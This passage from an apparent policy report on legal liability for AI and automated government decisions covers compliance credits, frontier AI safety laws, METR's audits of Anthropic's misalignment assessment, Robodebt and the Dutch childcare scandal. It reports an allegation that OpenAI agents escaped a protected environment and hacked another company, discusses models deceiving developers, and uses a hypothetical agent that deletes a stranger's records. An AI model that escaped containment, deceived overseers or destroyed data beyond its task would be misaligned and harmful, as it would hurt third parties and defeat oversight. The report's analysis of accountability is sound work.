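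Every company starts with 5 points. The score rises if, for example, senior managers took part in the offence or the company obstructed the investigation. It falls by 3 points if the company had an effective compliance programme. It falls by 5 if the company reports the offence promptly and before the authorities are about to find out, cooperates fully, and accepts responsibility. With a base fine of $10 million, the fine ranges are as follows.

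| Circumstances | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustments | 5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | $10–20 million |
| Effective programme | 2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | $4–8 million |
| Prompt self-report with full cooperation, no programme | 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | $0.5–2 million |
| Senior managers took part, at a company with 5,000 or more employees | 10 | 2.0 to 4.0 | $20–40 million |

The programme saves this company $6–12 million. Self-reporting saves more, and it lowers the score to the bottom of the scale, where credit for a programme saves nothing further. But a company without a programme will seldom discover an offence in time to report it first.

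To earn the credit, the company must have had the programme in place at the time of the offence. The programme needs written standards, a board that understands and oversees it, and someone who runs it day to day with enough resources and direct access to the board. The company must take reasonable care to keep people with a record of misconduct out of positions of authority, train its staff, audit the programme, and let employees report wrongdoing without fear of retaliation. It must also back the rules with incentives and discipline, reassess its risks periodically, and fix whatever failed. The offence alone does not prove the programme was ineffective. But the company loses the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting an offence it knows about. It also usually loses the credit if senior managers took part in the offence, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it.

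Courts almost never award this credit. A 2022 review by the US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, found that 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 had received it. By itself, the credit is also a weak incentive. If a company puts its chance of conviction at 2% a year, a saving of $6 million to $12 million is worth an expected $120,000 to $240,000 a year, which is less than a serious programme costs a large company.

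Compliance programmes matter more before trial, because prosecutors consider them when deciding whether to charge a company. Under the Justice Department's guidance, prosecutors assess whether a programme is well designed, whether the company gives it enough resources and applies it in earnest, and whether it works in practice. Since September 2024 the guidance has also covered how companies manage the risks of the AI they use.

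All this applies only if there is a crime. If an AI agent deletes a stranger's records and no human had the required state of mind, there is normally no conviction, and so no fine to reduce.

### The UK's "failure to prevent" offences

UK prosecutors long found it hard to convict large companies of crimes such as fraud, because they usually had to show that someone senior enough to count as the company's "directing mind" was guilty. In response, Parliament created a different kind of offence in section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010. A company commits this offence if a person associated with it, such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win business for it. The prosecution doesn't have to show that anyone senior knew. The company has a defence if it can prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

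Parliament used the same structure in 2017 for helping others to evade tax, and in 2023 for fraud. The fraud offence took effect on 1 September 2025 and carries an unlimited fine. It applies to organisations that meet at least two of three criteria: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. An organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none.

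These offences combine responsibility for acts with responsibility for decision frameworks. The prosecution proves an act, and the company then has to justify its framework. In most US negligence and product cases, the claimant bears the burden of proof on the framework.

The defence can be hard to establish. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment firm with about 30 staff, after its managing director paid bribes to win contracts. The firm had reported the bribes itself. It argued that a small local business needed only simple controls, and pointed to its general policies on honesty and to clauses in its contracts. The jury decided these were not adequate procedures.

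If a salesperson tells an AI agent to send false financial statements to a lender, the salesperson commits the fraud and the employer has to defend its procedures. If the agent invents the figures and no human acted dishonestly, the offence doesn't apply, because an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be an "associated person". Parliament could create a version for AI agents that doesn't require a human offender. A developer or operator would then be guilty if its agent did certain prohibited things, unless it proved that its safeguards were reasonable. This would spare victims and prosecutors much of the difficulty of proving what went wrong inside the model.

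### Laws that require a safety framework

Regulation can go further and penalise a bad framework, or a departure from a good one, before anyone is hurt. According to a legislative committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a strict California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to assess risks, put reasonable safeguards in place and undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. In the next round of state bills, legislators turned towards transparency and away from liability, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025).

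California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The law also protects whistleblowers and prohibits materially false statements about these risks.

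New York's RAISE Act originally also prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed to drop that ban from the final version and bring the act close to California's. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

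The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. Every provider must document its models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have the further duties in the table. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
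| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nearly the same | Similar; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
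| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $300 million, while the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. The American penalties will hurt such a company mainly through publicity or follow-on lawsuits. A developer that learns to train a better model with less computation may also fall below the computation threshold that triggers these rules, even though its model has become more dangerous.

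The most important difference is the standard each law applies. The EU requires developers to assess and reduce the risks, and a regulator can decide that they did too little. California mostly holds a developer to what it promised. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that two teams will review any model with strong hacking skills before employees use it, then skips the second review to meet a deadline. California's attorney general could seek a penalty even though nobody was harmed. If the developer had promised only one review, doing only one would have been lawful.

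A company that writes its own safety rules can also explain afterwards what it meant by them, which leaves room to dispute whether it broke them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong cyber capabilities. OpenAI denied any breach, saying the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

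Incident reporting rules also have gaps. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California's and New York's definitions of a critical safety incident generally require actual harm, such as death or injury, but also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A developer might therefore not have to report an agent that broke into a company's network and copied its files. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that FPF compares with these laws, would not have required actual harm.

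The case for this lighter approach is that legislators don't yet know which rules would work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. The report accepts that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, says instead that industry lobbying weakened the law. Both explanations may be true, since companies find laws written to gather evidence the easiest to accept.

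### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), it would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later substantial modifications. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that it would also have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

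Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions.

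Anthropic had meanwhile sent lawmakers its own draft bill, which *Politico* published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises the draft as weaker than the July version of FRONTIER.

| Proposal | Who checks the model | How a release could be stopped | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The regulator can block it | Stronger ones survive |
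| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Stronger ones survive |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | Overridden |

The proposals differ most in whether a developer can release a model before anyone has ruled on it. Under MONITOR, an unapproved model stays off the market, so the developer bears the burden of delay. Under FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft, the developer can release the model until somebody stops it, so the public bears the risk of delay. Stopping a model is harder still under Anthropic's draft, because the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would cause to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft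 does not require the court to consider the harm from failing to block the model.

FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, a weakness that MONITOR's licensing avoids. A developer would know that the regulator could block its model but not what it had to do to prevent that. Anthropic's draft goes further and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim still credits the draft with good provisions on security, failures to contain a model and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said after the leak that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

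Senate negotiators have considered a more traditional legal standard, a duty of care. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report relayed in September by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This standard would be closer to negligence than to SB 53, because a company could follow its own framework perfectly and still breach the duty.

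### Can outside audits prevent compliance on paper?

A company that writes the rules, keeps the records and reports on its own performance can formally comply with the law while changing very little. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organisations made this objection in a letter to Senate leaders. They argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety", and that companies decide how far voluntary transparency goes. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits.

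A company can also change a rule before the rule becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may well be improvements. SB 53 requires developers to publish their reasons for material changes, but nobody outside the company has to agree with those reasons.

Supporters of framework laws reply that outside auditors can tell a working programme from one that exists only on paper. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases for a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts, in a comment on Anthropic's draft that Hashim quotes, that without standards auditors will compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest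 price. Bullock's prediction seems more likely than Freedman's wherever the developer chooses and pays the auditor. For catastrophic risks, a bad audit may produce no visible outcome for years, so accountability for outcomes would come too late to keep auditors rigorous.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tested what an outsider can verify. In its August report, Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning their pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but made no redactions.

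Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

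So outsiders could see when an argument did not support its conclusion and when the public and private accounts differed. Both are useful against paper compliance. But Jurkovic and colleagues could not check the underlying facts, because they saw only what Anthropic had written. They also could not say with confidence that the models were safe. Better access would only partly have solved that problem, because nobody yet has a reliable test for misalignment.

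METR got much more access for its next assessment, including extensive non-public data, but could publish less of what it found. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. A law like SB 53 needs findings like this, which compare a company's conduct with its published rules, but readers have to take much of the evidence on trust.

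*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges was responding to Dario Amodei's pledge that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The charge about independence deserves to be taken seriously, but METR has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic can't have welcomed. It also concluded that a February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim about automated research. METR's lack of authority is the bigger problem. Its criticisms did not oblige Anthropic to change anything, whereas a bank supervisor's can lead to orders and fines.

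Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Much still depends on who may choose the auditors, what they may see, and what happens after a bad report. Even if all three are settled well, audits will be better at showing that a developer broke its promises than at showing that the promises were sufficient. Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether compliance programmes reduce wrongdoing.

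### A lawsuit against frontier development itself

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, asking the court to act without waiting for better frameworks. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems.

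The claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs identify five practices as unlawful, including developing artificial general intelligence and using AI to improve AI systems in a self-reinforcing cycle. As of 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

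Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by alleging that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a protected environment in July and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not find out for days. The plaintiffs use these incidents as evidence that the companies have a general practice of building systems they neither fully understand nor reliably control. The plaintiffs do not ask for compensation for any one break-in, so they need not trace a particular harm to a particular design choice.

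Much of the evidence in the complaint comes from the companies themselves. The complaint cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly, and a warning in Anthropic's share-offering documents that a catastrophic incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can underwrite. Such statements make it harder for a developer to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. The disclosures that framework laws encourage can therefore become evidence against the company that makes them.

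The plaintiffs face serious obstacles. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property. In a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter the practice it challenges. That may help the non-profits. They must also show that frontier development breaks a legal rule. No California statute forbids training a more capable model, and SB 53 was written on the assumption that companies will do it. The ban on "unfair" practices is looser, but to apply it a judge would have to weigh the benefits of an entire technology against its dangers, and judges usually leave that to legislators.

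If the plaintiffs won, the court would have to enforce the order. It would need a measure of what counts as "more capable" and a way to tell whether AI systems were directing research or merely helping with it. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, with access that no court has yet had. Both its staff and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence.

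## Who answers when a government's automated decision rules cause harm?

Judges are even more reluctant to weigh a decision framework's benefits against its dangers when the framework is a government's own policy. Anyone injured by a badly designed product can bring a claim against the company that sold it, but people harmed by a public body's badly designed decision rule often have no equivalent claim, even though they can't switch to another provider.

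### Why the law shields policy choices

Nobody can sue the US federal government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for wrongs that federal employees commit at work. The most important exception here, the discretionary function exception, keeps the government immune when an official exercises discretion, even if the official abuses it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress wanted to stop judges from "second-guessing" decisions grounded in social, economic and political policy. LSU Law Center's *Discretionary Acts* notes that most state tort claims acts have a similar exception.

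Courts first ask whether the official had a choice. In *Berkovitz v United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from a vaccine that regulators had allegedly licensed without the test data their own rules required. The discretionary function exception did not cover that alleged failure, because the rules left the regulators no choice. If the official did have a choice, the court asks whether it involved policy. Designing an automated benefits rule usually meets both conditions, since it requires trading accuracy against cost, speed and fraud control, so the exception will usually protect the government from suit. A victim would have a stronger claim if the agency had skipped a mandatory check.

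The Supreme Court left the exception's exact limits open in a 2025 case. Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) recounts how FBI agents followed a faulty GPS device to the wrong house near Atlanta, broke down the door and held a family at gunpoint. The Court let the family's suit continue but told a lower court to decide whether the exception applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that an element of choice might not be enough and that the choice had to involve a real policy judgment. Institute for Justice's *Federal Tort Claims Act*, from a group that represents plaintiffs, argues that courts have expanded the exception far beyond Congress's intent. But even Sotomayor's reading would probably protect the people who design a benefits formula.

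Automation adds another obstacle, because the Act covers only wrongs by government employees, and software is not an employee. If an agency runs an AI system itself, the victim has to identify an employee who was careless. The most likely candidates are the officials who chose and configured the system, whose decisions the exception protects best. If a contractor runs it, the victim normally has to sue the contractor. Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* explains that contractors have a defence if the government mandated the feature that caused the harm, though courts have been less willing to apply it outside the military. A developer that sold an agency its standard model would struggle to use this defence, because the developer designed the model itself.

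Courts in other common-law countries reach similar results through the duty of care. In *Nelson v Marchi* (2021), a woman injured her leg climbing over a snowbank that a Canadian city's ploughs had left beside parking spaces. Canada's Supreme Court held that the city could be liable, because clearing the snow that way was not a "core policy" decision. The Court identified core policy by looking at how senior the decision-makers were, how much they deliberated, and whether they were setting budgets or weighing values that a court cannot judge objectively. English courts ask whether a private person would owe a duty in the same position. That test doesn't help much when someone is wrongly billed, because negligence law seldom compensates purely financial loss or distress, whoever caused it.

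As a result, a decision often gets more protection from liability the more people it affects. A clerk who mistypes one claimant's income is easier to sue for negligence than a cabinet that approves a formula misstating every claimant's. The usual justification is that governments answer to voters and parliaments for their policies, and that damages could force them to divert money from other public needs. These are good reasons to keep judges from setting welfare rates, but they are much weaker when the formula breaks the government's own welfare law, or when its victims are too poor or unpopular to have much political influence.

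### What remains for the victims

A victim can ask a court for judicial review, in which the judge decides whether the government acted within its legal powers. The judge can set aside an unlawful decision but normally awards no damages. Restitution makes the government return money it had no right to take. Neither remedy requires proof that anyone was careless.

A claimant can get damages for misfeasance in public office only if an official had a guilty state of mind. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Jonathan Beach of Australia's Federal Court sets out the elements (Beach, 2026). A public officer must have acted beyond their legal powers and caused damage. The officer must also have known that they lacked the power, or been recklessly indifferent to this, and known that the act would probably harm the claimant, or been reckless about that. If an official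 commits this wrong at work, the government can be vicariously liable. Misfeasance is therefore a form of responsibility for acts that can apply to the people who design a decision framework.

Outside the courts, a public inquiry can compel witnesses and documents, and a government can set up a compensation scheme. Victims of the two scandals below needed nearly all of these routes.

### Robodebt

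From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process to look for overpaid welfare benefits. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who failed to do so received a debt.

The error was that entitlement depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman is unemployed for half the year, correctly reports no income, and receives $500 a fortnight. She then finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages out at $1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the system concludes that she should have received only $50 a fortnight while unemployed.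 It bills her for $450 in each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total, when she owes nothing. (These benefit rates are simplified.)

According to Beach, the government raised unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by taking tax refunds and money from bank accounts. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, twice faced demands for more than $14,000.

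In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised officials that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a briefing that said the law would have to change. He agreed that work on the changes should go ahead. Within weeks, the proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and said, falsely, that the way officials assessed income would stay the same. Cabinet approved it as part of a package that was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

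Tribunal members later rejected averaged debts in many individual cases, but the department did not appeal those rulings or change the scheme. When Madeleine Masterton brought a test case in 2019, the government reduced her debt to zero, which left the court nothing to decide. The government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, in November 2019, and the Federal Court declared her averaged debt unlawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that month and later promised refunds.

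A class action for restitution and negligence also began that month, and Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement in June 2021. The government paid A$112 million on top of the refunds. Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest, less legal costs. Murphy was not convinced that the government had known the scheme was unlawful. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021) quotes him as preferring a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation.

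A royal commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. These supported a new claim for misfeasance, and two members of the class sought to overturn the first settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, worth up to A$475 million in compensation plus A$73.5 million in costs. Most people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, through which they can receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. If the debts contributed to a person's death, close relatives and partners who became psychiatrically ill as a result can also claim.

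Because the case settled, no court has found that any official committed misfeasance. Beach thought the outcome of a trial would have depended mainly on what individual officials knew. In Beach's view, once the claimants had proved that knowledge, holding the government liable would have been "smooth sailing", and their case was stronger for the period from 2017, when the scheme's problems had become well known.

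Action against individuals came much later and achieved little:

- SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds* reports that 12 current and former public servants committed 97 breaches of their code of conduct. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department, was responsible for 12 of them.
- Parliament first had to settle a dispute over whether investigators could examine former department heads at all. The Australian Public Service Commission says an amendment in August 2024 cleared the way for findings against Campbell and a successor, Renée Leon.
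- In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people the royal commission had referred to it, and cleared the other four, including Morrison.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell told Social Services officers that the proposal would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging was central to it. It also found that Serena Wilson misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme in 2017, partly by leaving out the 2014 legal advice. The Commission referred neither for prosecution. Both had made important admissions under the Commission's investigative powers, but the law did not allow a criminal court to use admissions obtained that way, and the remaining evidence could not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

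The royal commission found that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed. *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026) presents the NACC's later decision as a rejection of the royal commission's key findings. But a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt, so clearing Morrison of corruption does not settle whether Morrison did the job properly. The Australian Greens complained that the scheme's "architects" had "walked away scot-free" (The Point, *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers*, 2026).

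### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and checked later whether they were entitled to it. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves and prove it. If they could not prove the full payment, the authority demanded the whole year's benefit back.

Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000. The parents have receipts for only €11,500, so about 4% of the cost is undocumented. A proportionate rule would reclaim the same share of the benefit, about €417. The all-or-nothing rule reclaimed the full €10,000. Some families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros over several years. The authority refused ordinary payment plans to parents it labelled as fraudulent or grossly negligent, often on thin evidence. Many lost their savings, homes or jobs.

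Risk scoring helped decide who faced this treatment. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to select applications for officials to check. The officials could not see why the model gave an application a high score. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which in effect moved money within the state.

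In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo that criticised its treatment of a group of parents and advised compensating them. Managers did not follow the advice. In August the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families in that group and called the authority's approach disproportionately harsh. But the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, kept upholding full recovery until October 2019, when it decided that the law had always allowed a proportionate approach.

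A parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), reported in December 2020 that the government had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It also criticised parliament for writing harsh legislation and the courts for upholding it. The junior finance minister, Menno Snel, had resigned a year earlier. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, two months before a scheduled election. Prime Minister Mark Rutte went on to lead the next cabinet. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. Palmen is now the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

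Early estimates put the number of affected families at about 26,000, but the government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each receives at least €30,000, and those with greater losses can claim more. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget for the recovery operation is approaching €12 billion. That is nearly €300,000 per recognised parent, although the budget also covers administration, debt relief and help for children.

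Assessing so many losses individually has been slow. The foundation that most parents choose completes about 300 claims a month but needs to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The government's online route takes about a third as long, but only one parent in five uses it. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that the government will probably miss the target of finishing by the end of 2027, and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

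The state may have to pay more compensation, because a court in The Hague has held it liable for harm to an affected parent's children. In *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, members of parliament van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked the government about the ruling on 3 December.

### What each route achieved

| Route | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Individual appeals | Cancelled single debts; the scheme continued | Mostly failed until 2019 |
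| A leading court case | Ended reliance on averaging alone | Ended all-or-nothing recovery |
| Public inquiry | Found the evidence behind the second settlement | Brought down the cabinet |
| Collective compensation | A$112 million, then up to A$475 million, plus refunds | At least €30,000 per recognised parent |
| Action against individuals | Findings of misconduct; nobody referred for prosecution by the anti-corruption body | Ministers resigned; no criminal investigation of the tax authority |

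Individual appeals did the least to change the rules. A government can lose a hundred appeals and still apply the rule to everyone who does not appeal, especially if the rulings are unpublished. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing significant first-instance decisions and making sure that senior officials saw them. The leading cases stopped the rules but did not compensate people for the years of stress. Compensation required a class action in Australia and a government scheme in the Netherlands. The inquiries in both countries showed that officials had received warnings, which the documents in any one family's case would seldom reveal.

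Under Robodebt, each debt that rested on averaging alone was unlawful in itself, even if the staff who sent the letter did not know it. Withnell and Wilson also deliberately misled other officials, which would have been wrong whatever the scheme did. Robodebt therefore mostly does not fit the explanation sometimes given for such scandals, that every official's act looked lawful and only the scheme as a whole was unlawful. That explanation better fits the officials who drafted a letter, built the software or signed off the savings estimate, who might have seen nothing improper in that one task.

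It also fits the Dutch officials better, at least those who reclaimed a full year's benefit over a small gap in the receipts, because they were applying the law as the country's highest administrative court then interpreted it. It does not excuse the use of citizenship in the risk model, or the managers who had Palmen's memo and did nothing. In both countries, some individuals had clearly done wrong, but punishing them would not have repaid anyone or corrected the formula.

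### How a trained AI agent would differ

The averaging rule can be stated in one sentence, and anyone with payslips could check the result. Once the government had conceded that the rule was unlawful in Amato's case, it had no good argument for applying it to anyone else. Suppose that a welfare department instead asked an AI agent to find overpayments. The agent might average one person's income, misread another's payslip and get a third case right. A ruling on the first debt would be little help in deciding the second, and the claimants would find it harder to show that they had enough in common for a class action. They would probably do better to challenge the department's decision to let the agent issue debts without a human check, since that decision affected all of them.

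Publishing the rule would also help less if the rule were a trained model. The royal commission recommended that departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and that the government consider a body to audit automated decisions. An expert who read the averaging formula could have found the flaw in minutes. The same expert would learn little from a trained model's weights, so the audit body would have to test the model on many realistic cases. The Dutch risk model was somewhat similar because it had learned its scores from data, but it only selected people for checks, and the rule that ruined them was written by humans.

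Misfeasance would also be harder to prove. An official who knew that Robodebt used averaging, and had read the legal advice, knew what was wrong with every averaged debt, whereas an official who deploys an AI agent may know only that it makes mistakes in a few per cent of cases. Ignoring test results or a run of successful appeals could amount to recklessness, but a general awareness that AI systems make mistakes probably would not.

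Restitution would work just as well if an AI agent wrongly demanded money, because the government would still have the money. But restitution would not help someone whose benefits application the agent had deleted or whose medical records it had exposed, because the government would have gained nothing it could give back.

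## What must criminal law prove, and what is missing when an AI agent acts?

Misfeasance was hard to prove against the officials behind Robodebt because it requires a guilty state of mind, and most serious crimes require one too. The prosecution must also prove that the defendant did something the law forbids, or failed to do something it requires, and that this caused any harm that is part of the crime.

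When a burglar breaks a window, one person supplies all of these elements. With an AI agent, they are divided between the agent and the people around it. The agent carries out the harmful act but has no state of mind that the law recognises. The people do have states of mind that the law recognises, but they did something else, usually earlier and usually harmless in itself.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have partly adopted, ranks states of mind from most to least blameworthy.

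| State of mind | What the defendant must have thought | A version of the storage example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanted the result | A user tells the agent to wipe the second company's records |
| Knowledge | Was practically certain of the result | A user recognises the folder on the agent's list and approves the deletion anyway, just to free up space |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | An operator has seen the agent delete strangers' files and still gives it the whole server |
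| Negligence | Should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't | An operator never checks who else uses the server |

For recklessness and negligence, the conduct must also be a "gross deviation" from acceptable behaviour. Criminal negligence is therefore more serious than the carelessness that makes someone liable for damages, and it is seldom enough for a conviction unless somebody dies. Some regulatory offences, such as selling contaminated food, require no guilty state of mind, but their penalties are usually light.

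### Four possible defendants in the storage example

In the original example, the user typed an instruction to free up space and didn't know that the other company's folder existed. The act was lawful and its purpose was innocent. However much damage followed, a charge against the user fails because the user lacked the required state of mind.

A prosecutor would have a slightly stronger case against the operator. Suppose the owner of the small business knew that the server was shared, had read about agents deleting the wrong files, and gave the agent full access with no approval step. A prosecutor could call that reckless, but would have to show that the owner actually thought about the risk. Even then, the owner's conduct might not match any offence. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for instance, covers people who recklessly impair data only if they knew their actions were unauthorised,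 and this owner believed the agent was tidying the business's own files.

An engineer at the developer had chosen some of the training data a year earlier and had never heard of the server. Testing, a release decision, the operator's permissions and the user's instruction all came between the engineer's work and the deletion, so a court could well find the work too remote to be a legal cause.

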